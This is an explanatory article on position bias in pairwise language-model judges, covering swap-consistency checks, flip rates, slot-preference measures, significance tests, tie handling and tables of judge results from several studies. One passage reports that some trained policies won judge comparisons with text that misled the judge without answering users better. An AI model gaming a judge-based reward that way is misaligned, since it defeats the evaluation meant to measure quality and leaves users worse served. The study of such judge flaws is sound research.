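# Position bias in pairwise language-model judges and swap-consistency checks

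## How a language model compares two answers

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers and companies use such judges where no answer key exists. No program can check a travel plan or a piece of advice the way it checks a sum, and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out a protocol that later work still follows. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the pairs where both named a winner, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

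A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of text, so one of the two answers has to come first. An answer's place in the prompt, first or second, is its slot. The slot should not affect the verdict, but the verdict often changes when the two answers swap slots. A judge that systematically favours one slot, whatever the answers are, has a position bias.

### The prompt and the verdict

The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote contains instructions, then the user's question, then the two answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. The instructions ask the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before deciding. They also tell it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge must end its reply with A, B or C, where C means a tie.

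Software then has to turn the judge's output into a verdict, most simply by searching the reply for the final code. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge writes no explanation, and the program takes whichever of A, B and C is most probable as the next token (the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses the probabilities themselves. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the judge would continue with "1" and "2", the strength of its preference for the answer in the first slot is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, the preference is 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a verdict alone would record only that the first answer won. Other judges give graded verdicts, typically on five levels from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is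 much better".

All of these verdicts refer to a slot, so the evaluator has to translate "A" back into whichever answer was in slot A for that prompt. A short program in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) randomly chooses which answer goes first, records the order, sends the prompt, and swaps the labels in the verdict if the answers were swapped. A mistake at this step would credit wins to the wrong model, and in the results it could look much like a fault of the judge.

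The main alternative is to show the model one answer at a time and ask for a score, so the score can't depend on the order of the answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call this point-wise judging in *From Generation to Judgment*. It needs fewer model calls than comparison but separates answers less well. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), both judges were more accurate when comparing than when scoring, and one gave tied scores in half of the pairs from the same stage of training.

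To compare two models, an evaluator puts many questions to both, collects a verdict on each pair of answers, and computes the win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A model with 400 wins, 100 ties and 250 losses over 750 questions has a win rate of (400 + 50)/750, or 60%. At 50%, the verdicts favor neither model overall. Evaluators score graded verdicts in different ways. The benchmark in *Before the Action* (2026) gives a clear win 1 point and a slight win 0.75, down to 0 for a clear loss, while other evaluators collapse the five levels to 1, 0.5 and 0, so that a slight win counts as much as a clear one.

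### Three uses of the verdicts

The most familiar use of pairwise judging is to rank models on a benchmark. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many comparisons a full tournament needs. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, so one judge would make 173,250 comparisons on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a popular benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, therefore compare every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor, which reduces the number to 16,500. The models are then ranked by their win rates against the anchor or by a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor i a strength sᵢ such that i beats j with probability exp(sᵢ)/(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)). Fixed reference answers are still in use. In *Training LLM Judges from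 Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 compares new answers with the Arena-Hard reference answers.

Small errors can change these rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered two models, one of which does better against the anchor on 55% of the questions where their results differ. An evaluator needs 617 such questions to establish that this model really is ahead. Because the models get the same result on many questions, the 750-question benchmark would have to grow to 1,012 questions with the most informative anchor the researchers tried and 1,372 with the least informative. A bias of a few percentage points is thus large enough to reorder close competitors if one of them occupies the favoured slot more often than the other.

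The second use is in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. (The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the word more strictly, for the probability with which the model returns a given answer to a given prompt.) A program can often compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but it cannot do this for an essay, so a judge can assign the reward instead.

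*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pairwise judge to compute rewards during training. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, the judge compares them with one another, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average, so an answer gains only by doing better than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as it did with a judge that scored each answer separately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by picking one answer from the group at random and comparing the rest only with that one. It runs each comparison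 in both orders, which takes 2(n − 1) calls for n answers, or 14 for a group of eight.

A reward of this sort stands in for quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can over-optimize it. Liu and colleagues saw something like this when some of their policies won comparisons with text that misled the judge but didn't answer the user any better.

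Third, testers can evaluate the judge itself, which requires pairs for which they already know the better answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built 350 such pairs for *JudgeBench* from questions with known solutions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions on which it produced both right and wrong answers. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style is much the same, and a judge has to find the error to choose well.

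Few test sets have labels as reliable as those. RewardBench, another common test set, combines labels from different kinds of sources. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested every language-model judge on 1,500 RewardBench pairs and the 350 from JudgeBench, each in both orders. Some pairs have no correct winner. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that named a winner chose the minority answer. The researchers point out that disagreement alone does not prove that a question is a matter of taste. But when both answers are correct and one is fuller while the other is more direct, the label records somebody's preference. High accuracy on labelled pairs also does not show that a judge is fit to supply the reward in training; *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats such accuracy as necessary but not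 sufficient.

### One pair in both orders

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question "Why does bread dough rise?" Answer X is "Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas." Answer Y is "Yeast makes gas. Keep the dough somewhere warm and it will rise faster." The judge first receives X in the first slot and Y in the second. In the order swap, it receives the same question and answers with the slots exchanged. It has no tie option, so it must pick X or Y each time, which gives four possible outcomes across the two verdicts.

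| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First slot | Second slot | X wins twice |
| Second slot | First slot | Y wins twice |
| First slot | First slot | The first slot wins twice |
| Second slot | Second slot | The second slot wins twice |

If a judge picks the same slot before and after the two answers are swapped, its verdict depends on their order. A judge that replies "A" both times can look consistent, but it has chosen a different answer each time. The swap works as a test because, according to *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a judge that prefers one of the answers, rather than a position, picks that answer in either slot.

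Many judges choose their words partly at random, so they may change their verdict even when the identical prompt is run again. If a judge contradicts itself on a single pair when the answers are swapped, that could therefore be chance, unlike a steady lean towards one slot over hundreds of pairs.

A judge that picks the same answer in both orders may still be biased or wrong. If X wins twice, the judge may still favour the first slot, with X so much better that the bias could not change the verdict. The judge may also be wrong both times, since a consistent preference for the worse answer would survive the swap.

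Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and organised. When the Vicuna answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one, again as more detailed. It chose the first answer both times and gave a plausible explanation each time, even though the prompt told it to disregard order. Later models show this weakness too. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, the verdicts from the two orders disagreed on more than a fifth of the matches.

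A tie option raises the number of possible combinations to nine: the four above, a tie in both orders, and four in which the judge names a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Two answers can be equally right or equally wrong, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) includes a "no preference" verdict because a forced choice between such answers would add noise. But evaluators then need a rule for when the two verdicts differ, and their rules vary, so the same verdicts can yield different results. Tan and colleagues count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win, and treat contradictory verdicts or two ties as a failure to find the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues call contradictory verdicts a tie, while *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* resolves contradictory verdicts with a random draw.

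Contradictory verdicts mainly make an evaluation less precise, but in training they become part of what the policy learns from. The reward prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) always places the policy's answer in slot A and a high-quality reference answer in slot B. If the judge favored the first slot, the policy would win some comparisons because of its position, even though it controls only the text of its answer. This leaves open what an order-dependent verdict shows about the two answers, and what a model trained on such verdicts would learn.

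## What position bias is and how it is measured

A verdict can change after an order swap because of chance, a bias towards one slot, or the label on an answer. To separate these causes, suppose the judge compares answers X and Y many times in each order. Let a be the probability that it picks X when X comes first, and b the probability when X comes second. The order effect on this pair is d = a − b. If the judge picks X in 70% of runs when X is first and in 50% when X is second, d is 0.2. Y gains the same amount from coming first, since the judge picks it in 50% of runs when it is first and in 30% when it is second.

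A judge has a position bias on a set of pairs if the average of d over those pairs differs from zero. A positive average means the judge favours the first slot. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this primacy in *Judging the Judges*, and they call a preference for the second slot recency. Order effects on individual pairs can go in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, so a judge may be very sensitive to order and still have no position bias in this sense.

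### Noise, labels and content

Suppose a judge chooses effectively at random between two equally good limericks. Its verdict changes after half of all order swaps, but it also changes half the time when the evaluator resends the identical prompt. Each limerick wins half of its comparisons from either slot, so a and b are both 0.5 and the order effect is zero.

In the usual prompt, where answer A comes first, a judge that always picks the answer labelled A and a judge that always picks the first answer both reply "A" before and after the swap. To tell them apart, the evaluator can leave the answers in place and exchange their labels, so that B appears above A. The judge that follows the label then switches to the second answer, while the judge that favours the first slot still picks the first.

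A judge that always picks the longer answer has a flip rate of zero. Given a 300-word pancake recipe and a 120-word one, it picks the longer recipe in either order. But if the evaluator runs only one order and the longer answers happen to come first, the judge will seem to favour the first slot.

| What decides the verdict | Same prompt again | Answers swapped | Labels exchanged, answers left in place |
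|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Winner changes half the time | Winner changes half the time | Winner changes half the time |
| The label A | Same winner | Other answer wins | Other answer wins |
| Length | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| The first slot | Same winner | Other answer wins | Same winner |

An ordinary order swap changes both the position and the label of each answer. Most published measurements of position bias therefore include any label preference too, and only experiments that vary position and label separately can distinguish the two effects.

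Position bias can also distort measurements of how a judge responds to content. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took their test pairs from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that always shows the better answer first. A judge that favors the first slot looks accurate on such data, so they reshuffled the pairs to put the better answer first in half of them. An evaluator can also separate a preference for length or style from position bias by averaging the verdicts over both orders, as another study titled *Judging the Judges* (2026) does.

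### Counting flips and their direction

Suppose a judge without a tie option compares n pairs of answers, each in both orders. Let C be the number of pairs in which the same answer wins twice, F the number in which the first slot wins twice, and S the number in which the second slot wins twice. Swap consistency is C/n. The flip rate is (F + S)/n, or one minus swap consistency. Slot preference is (F − S)/(2n), which runs from −0.5 for a judge that always picks the second slot to 0.5 for one that always picks the first.

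Suppose a judge compares 400 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 280 pairs, the first slot both times in 85, and the second slot both times in 35. The flip rate is 120/400, or 30%, and slot preference is (85 − 35)/800, or 0.0625. If the 120 flipped pairs had split 60 and 60, the flip rate would still be 30%, but slot preference would be zero. The flip rate therefore doesn't show which slot the judge favors. Flips in opposite directions cancel in slot preference, so it doesn't show how many occurred. Both measures also depend on the test set, because a judge rarely changes its verdict when one answer is obviously better.

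Many studies report neither number and use the first-slot share instead, the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define position bias as |P(first) − 0.5| over both orders. For verdicts without ties this is slot preference with its sign removed. A pair that keeps its winner gives one verdict to each slot, because the winner sits in the first slot once and in the second slot once. A pair in F gives two verdicts to the first slot, and a pair in S gives it none. Hence

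P(first) − 0.5 = (C + 2F)/(2n) − 1/2 = (F − S)/(2n).

In the example, the judge picks the response in the first slot in 280 + 170 = 450 of 800 verdicts, or 56.25%. The absolute value does not show which slot the judge favours, and flips in opposite directions cancel in this measure too.

Slot preference can never exceed half the flip rate. The difference between two counts is at most their sum, so |F − S| ≤ F + S, and dividing by 2n gives

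|slot preference| ≤ flip rate/2.

The two sides are equal only when the judge favors the same slot in every flipped pair. In the example, the value is 0.0625 rather than the limit of 0.15 because 35 of the flips favored the other slot.

This limit is useful for reading the literature because papers name the measures differently. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a "position-bias score" for a judge of video pairs that is really its flip rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" to mean the share of 50 runs on a question that disagree with the most common verdict. A position bias of 0.16 means that 16% of the pairs flipped if the number is a flip rate, but at least 32% if it is a first-slot share minus one half.

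### A sign test on the flipped pairs

A surplus of 50 pairs for the first slot could be luck. The paired sign test checks this using only the flipped pairs. If order has no effect, a flipped pair is equally likely to land in F or in S. This holds even for a noisy judge. When the judge picks X with probability a in either order, it picks the first slot twice with probability a(1 − a) and the second slot twice with probability (1 − a)a. The number of pairs in F then behaves like the number of heads in F + S tosses of a fair coin, and the surplus in standard deviations is

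z = (F − S)/√(F + S).

For 85 and 35, z is 50/√120, or about 4.6. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. For 60 and 60, z is zero.

The 800 verdicts can't be treated as separate coin tosses, because the 280 consistent pairs always contribute exactly 280 verdicts to each slot. A test that treats them that way gives a z of only 3.5 for the first slot's 450 wins. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software that has language models compare pieces of writing, describes a change from this test to the paired one. In its archived results for one prompt, GPT-4o picked the same winner in both orders in 83.7% of pairs, and the first slot won 41.8% of the verdicts. The 20 writing samples make 190 pairs, so these shares correspond to 31 flips, all to the second slot. The old test gave a p-value of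 0.002 (the probability of a result at least this uneven if the judge had no bias), while a paired test on the 31 flips gives about one in a billion.

A significance test can detect a trivial bias in a large sample and miss a serious one in a small sample, so the estimated size of the bias needs a margin of error. In the 400-pair example, a 95% interval for slot preference runs from about 0.036 to 0.089. With the 60–60 split, it runs from about −0.027 to 0.027. The second interval rules out a large net preference on similar pairs, but not a small one.

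### Accuracy in each order and the preference-fairness score

An evaluator who knows the better answer in each pair can also compare the judge's accuracy before and after the swap. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for judges of images. It shows each pair in the benchmark's original order, then in reverse, and takes the difference between the two accuracies. The meaning of this difference depends on how the benchmark arranged its pairs. Suppose the better answer always comes first in the original order, and the judge in the 400-pair example is right about 240 of the 280 pairs that keep their winner. Its accuracy is then (240 + 85)/400, or 81.25%, in the original order and (240 + 35)/400, or 68.75%, in reverse. The difference of 12.5 points is (F − S)/n, which is twice the slot preference.

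If the better answer instead comes first in a random half of the pairs, the bias helps the judge as often as it hurts, and accuracy is near 75% in both orders. The difference is close to zero although the judge is just as biased. More generally, if the better answer comes first in a share q of the pairs, and its placement is unrelated to the direction of the flips, the expected difference is (2q − 1)(F − S)/n. A small difference is therefore weak evidence of an unbiased judge unless the evaluator also knows q. A large difference does show that many verdicts flipped, because the two accuracies can differ only on pairs that flipped. For example, one judge's accuracy in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* fell from 84.5% in one order to 49.9% in the other, so at least 34.6% of its verdicts must have changed.

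Shi and colleagues wanted a single score for the direction of the bias and were dissatisfied with two older ones. One divides the number of flips towards each slot by the number of all pairs, which in their view makes results from data sets of different sizes hard to compare. The other divides by the number of flipped pairs only, which they rightly object is too harsh on consistent judges. A judge that flips on 2 of 400 pairs, both times to the first slot, would count as 100% primacy, though its slot preference is only 0.0025. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports such shares but also prints the counts behind them, so readers can see how many flips each share is based on.

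Their own score, preference fairness, combines the two. In the notation above, the raw score is

S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S).

They then rescale it so that −1 means that every pair goes to the first slot twice, 0 means no preference, and 1 means that every pair goes to the second slot twice. For verdicts without ties, the formula is simpler than it looks. The raw score equals (S² − F²)/(F + S), which is just S − F. Its possible values run from −n to n, so after rescaling

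preference fairness = (S − F)/n = −2 × slot preference.

The judge in the example scores −0.125. Preference fairness thus reduces to the difference between the two shares of all pairs that Shi and colleagues set out to replace. This is not a problem, because a share doesn't grow with the size of the data set, although a small set makes it less precise. But like slot preference, preference fairness can't distinguish a perfectly consistent judge from one whose many flips cancel, because both score zero. The published scores are also averages over tasks, so primacy on one task can offset recency on another.

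| Measure | Formula without ties | 85 and 35 | 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | C/n | 70% | 70% |
| Flip rate | (F + S)/n | 30% | 30% |
| Slot preference | (F − S)/(2n) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| First-slot share | \|P(first) − 0.5\| | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Accuracy difference, better answer always first | (F − S)/n | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Preference fairness | (S − F)/n | −0.125 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues also estimate how far apart two answers are in quality, so that they can relate this gap to position bias. They take the win rate of one model's answers against another's, counting ties and flipped pairs as half a win, and measure its distance from 50%. This estimate comes from the verdicts of the same judge, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. It also depends on swap consistency, because every flipped pair pulls the win rate towards 50%. A judge with a flip rate of 30% can't show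 a gap above 35 percentage points, however different the answers are. This arithmetic must explain some of the correlation they report between wide gaps and consistent verdicts, though clear differences are plausibly also easier to judge.

### Why the same prompt has to run twice

Noise alone produces flips that split evenly between the slots, so a lopsided split such as 85 and 35 points to a real order effect even without repeats. An even split can come from noise or from order effects that cancel out. For example, two judges might both flip on 120 of 400 pairs, 60 in each direction. The first judge gives consistent verdicts on 160 pairs and chooses at random on the other 240, half of which flip. The second never chooses at random, but it always picks the first answer on 60 pairs of short answers and the second answer on 60 pairs of long ones. Every measure in the table is the same for both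 judges. Rerunning the original prompts distinguishes them, because the random judge again changes about 120 verdicts and the other changes none.

Lukassen and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure they call the excess: the share of verdicts that change after a swap, minus the share that change when the identical prompt runs again. The probabilities a and b show why it works. Verdicts from the two orders name different winners with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of those two from the probability for the swap leaves

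expected excess = (a − b)² = d².

Because the excess depends on the square of each order effect, effects in opposite directions add up, whereas they would cancel in slot preference. Squaring also makes moderate effects look very small in a noisy judge. For the pair with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the winner changes after 50% of swaps and 46% of reruns, so an order effect of 20 points produces an excess of only 4. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, but they consider the error small for the mostly consistent judges they tested.

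They use a permutation test to decide whether an excess could be due to chance. For each pair, a program decides at random whether to exchange the verdict from the rerun with the verdict from the swap. It then recomputes the excess, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. If order makes no difference, the real excess should resemble the shuffled ones. They call it a bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval is also above 5 points.

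Repeat stability is worth reporting separately, and studies calculate it in different ways. Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and count how often the verdicts match. Shi and colleagues take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict on each prompt and average it over all prompts:

repeat stability = (1/N) Σⱼ (largest number of identical verdicts on prompt j)/(number of runs of prompt j).

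A judge that chooses between two answers by tossing a fair coin averages 0.5 on the measure of matching verdicts. It averages 0.75 on the other measure with the three runs that Shi and colleagues used, because at least two of any three tosses agree. A score of 0.9 on that measure is therefore only 0.15 above chance.

A judge can have high repeat stability and still have position bias. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly stable and as biased as possible. Two of the judges they tested showed both traits to a lesser degree, with stability above 0.95 and a first-slot share more than 0.10 away from one half. Measured stability also depends on how the judge is rerun. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the instability in that study may include order effects as well as noise.

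Many evaluators set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Reruns then almost always agree, even when the judge has hardly any preference and any small edit to the prompt might change the verdict. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. At temperature zero, a rerun can therefore rule out random sampling as the cause of a flip, but it can't show that the judge reacts more to order than to other trivial changes. A better control would be to reword the prompt while keeping its meaning the same.

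Order effects that cancel out on average can still change which answer wins in individual cases. In a related setting, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied how the order of items in a scoring rubric affects judges. Even for the judge with the lowest average bias, changing how order was handled changed the top-ranked answer in 21–38% of cases.

### What a tie option changes

If the judge can declare a tie, the evaluator has to decide which pairs count as flipped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores a win for the first slot as 1, a tie as 0 and a win for the second slot as −1, and calls a pair consistent if the swap exactly reverses the sign. Under this rule, two ties are consistent, but a win followed by a tie is not. Han and colleagues' formula counts a flip when both orders give the same sign. Taken literally, it would count two ties as a flip,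 but not a win followed by a tie. Flip rates from judges that often declare ties are comparable only if the evaluators used the same rule.

Leaving ties in the denominator distorts the first-slot share more. Suppose 400 pairs yield 800 verdicts, with 300 for the first slot, 300 for the second and 200 ties. The judge favours neither slot, yet P(first) is 300/800, or 0.375, and |P(first) − 0.5| is 0.125, which looks like a substantial bias. Now suppose the first slot wins 400 verdicts and the second 200, with 200 ties. P(first) is exactly 0.5, so a judge that picks the first slot twice as often as the second appears to have no bias. Yagubyan's index has this weakness because it takes the share of questions on which the first answer won most runs, grouping ties with wins for the second answer, and compares that share with one half.

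Counting a tie as half a win for each slot fixes the calculation. The even-handed judge then has a first-slot share of 0.5, and the biased one has (400 + 100)/800, or 0.625. Dropping the ties is also defensible, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie can then look very biased because of a few decisions. The safest option is to report all three shares: first-slot wins, second-slot wins and ties. *FiRE* (2026), which tests judges of machine translation, pools the verdicts from both orders and reports the distribution of choices this way, calling it "position fairness".

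Slot preference can miss position bias when the judge declares ties, because it counts only pairs in which the same slot wins in both orders. Suppose that in every pair the judge prefers the answer in the first slot in one order and declares a tie in the other. Slot preference is then zero, although the first slot never loses. If ties count as half wins, the first-slot share is 0.75.

A scale that includes ties can capture such partial leanings. *The Format is the Filter* numbers the five levels of a graded verdict from 2 (a clear win for the first slot) to −2, then splits each pair of verdicts into a preference q for one answer and a bias b towards the first slot. The verdict should be q + b when that answer is first and −q + b when it is second, so b is half the sum of the two verdicts and q is half the difference. For example, if the judge calls the answer much better when it is first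 but declares a tie when it is second, the verdicts are 2 and 0, and both q and b equal 1.

The split assumes that the five levels are evenly spaced, and it fails near the ends of the scale. With a true q of 2 and a true b of 1, the first verdict should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. The second verdict is −1, so the calculation gives a bias of 0.5, half the real value. A very good answer can therefore make the measured bias too small. *The Format is the Filter* also has each judge compare an answer with itself. Neither copy can be better, so if the judge picks a winner, the cause must be the slot, the label or chance.

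## How strong the bias is and when it appears

The first measurements, in 2023, found order effects large enough to reverse which of two models won. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second.

Zheng and colleagues ran a harsher test in the same year, giving three judges pairs of nearly identical answers. With the default prompt, Claude-v1 picked the same winner after the swap in only 23.8% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%. These figures show the bias near its worst, because a judge has little besides order to go on when two answers hardly differ. When the verdict changed with the order, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. This was true even of GPT-3.5, although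 ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, had favoured the second answer in the test by Wang and colleagues.

### Flip rates in 2026

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published a much larger survey of 21 judges from nine companies. They ran every judge at temperature zero in March and April 2026. They measured position bias for all 21 on MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers that human experts had already compared. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates and repeat stability on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The table shows 12 of these 17.

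| Judge | Reported position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeat stability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 0.946 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |
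| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

On average, the 17 judges changed their verdict on 9.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 17.3% of the JudgeBench pairs when the answers were swapped. These rates are far below those of 2023, but the pairs are different, so the drop doesn't measure how much judges have improved. Even at a rate of 10%, the winner depends on answer order for 75 questions in a 750-question benchmark.

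Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest repeat stability of the 17 judges, with Krippendorff's alpha scores of 0.992 and 0.988 (alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). They also had the largest reported position bias of all 21 judges. When the order of the answers is swapped, Qwen 3 8B's verdict flips on 18.9% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 12.2%. Noise can't explain these flips, because both models almost always give the same verdict when the same prompt is run again.

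MiniMax M2.7 flips almost as often as Qwen 3 8B, but it has the lowest repeat stability of the 17 judges and a reported bias of only 0.020. Its flips are probably a mixture of noise and order effects that cancel out. Kimi K2.5 also has almost no reported bias but flips on nearly one pair in ten.

### Bias figures that are too large for the flip rates

The reported bias of Qwen 3 8B is hard to reconcile with its flip rate. Without ties, the first-slot share can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate, which would be 0.0945 for this judge, but the reported difference is 0.192. The reported bias exceeds this limit for nine of the 17 judges, and for four of them (Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) it exceeds the full flip rate.

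Norman and colleagues took the two numbers from separate runs. That could explain small mismatches, but the bias of a judge as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B should not double from one run to the next. Ties are a more likely cause. Judges may declare a tie on MT-Bench, and the paper does not explain how ties are counted in the first-slot share. If ties count toward the total, a judge with no position bias that declares a tie in 38% of its verdicts picks the first slot in 31% of all verdicts, which gives an apparent bias of 0.19. Excluding ties could also produce the mismatch, but only if Qwen 3 8B declared a tie in more than half of its verdicts.

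Ties may account for part of the ranking by position bias, so the flip rates are the firmer evidence for now. The researchers promise to release every verdict, which would settle the question.

### Which slot judges favour

Norman and colleagues published the size of each judge's bias but not its direction. *BayesJudge* (October 2026) reports counts that show both. In that study, three judges compared summaries of news articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The judges ran at temperature zero and had to reply with only A, B, or C, where C meant a tie.

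| Judge | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Other changes, such as a win and a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs but did not report a total with these counts. The total must be at least 908, the sum of the last row, so the counts very probably cover the full sample. If so, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot in both orders on 79.5% of pairs and has a slot preference of about −0.40, close to the −0.5 of a judge that always picks the second answer. GPT-4o-mini's slot preference is −0.12.

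DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a position bias of −0.015, and the researchers describe it as effectively unaffected by position. The effect is small but probably not zero. If position had no effect, 106 flips would split as unevenly as 38 to 68 only about once in 200 tries.

All three judges lean towards the second slot, but not all judges do. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi and colleagues tested 15 older judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks. They paired many models' answers with those of one fixed opponent per benchmark, which gave 2,400 pairs on MT-Bench and 1,120 on DevBench. The table converts their preference-fairness scores into slot preference, so positive numbers mean the judge favours the first slot.

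| Judge | Swap consistency, MT-Bench | Swap consistency, DevBench | Slot preference, MT-Bench | Slot preference, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | −0.010 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| o1-mini | 76% | 84% | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 84% | −0.115 | −0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | −0.005 | −0.110 |
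| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 69% | −0.110 | −0.145 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | −0.090 | −0.375 |

On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges favoured the second slot, though several only barely. Four judges, including GPT-4, favoured one slot on MT-Bench and the other on DevBench. All four Claude models leaned towards the second slot on both benchmarks, while GPT-4o leaned towards the first on both. The company that built a judge may therefore be a rough guide to the direction of its bias, but it is no guide to the size, which for Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost nothing on MT-Bench to −0.110 on DevBench.

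The size of the bias can vary widely for a single model. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs, and its reported bias of 0.041 was mid-range among the models tested. On SummEval, it picked the second slot in both orders for nearly four pairs out of five. The two tests differ in the kind of text, how close the answers are, and the prompt, since *BayesJudge* allowed no explanation before the verdict. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, also varied between tests. Its swap consistency was 57% on MT-Bench and 23% on DevBench, where almost all of its flips favored the second slot.

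To know how biased a judge will be on a task, an evaluator therefore has to measure the bias on that task. In *BayesJudge*, the apparent preference for the second slot could instead be a preference for its label, "Assistant B".

### Close answers and hard questions

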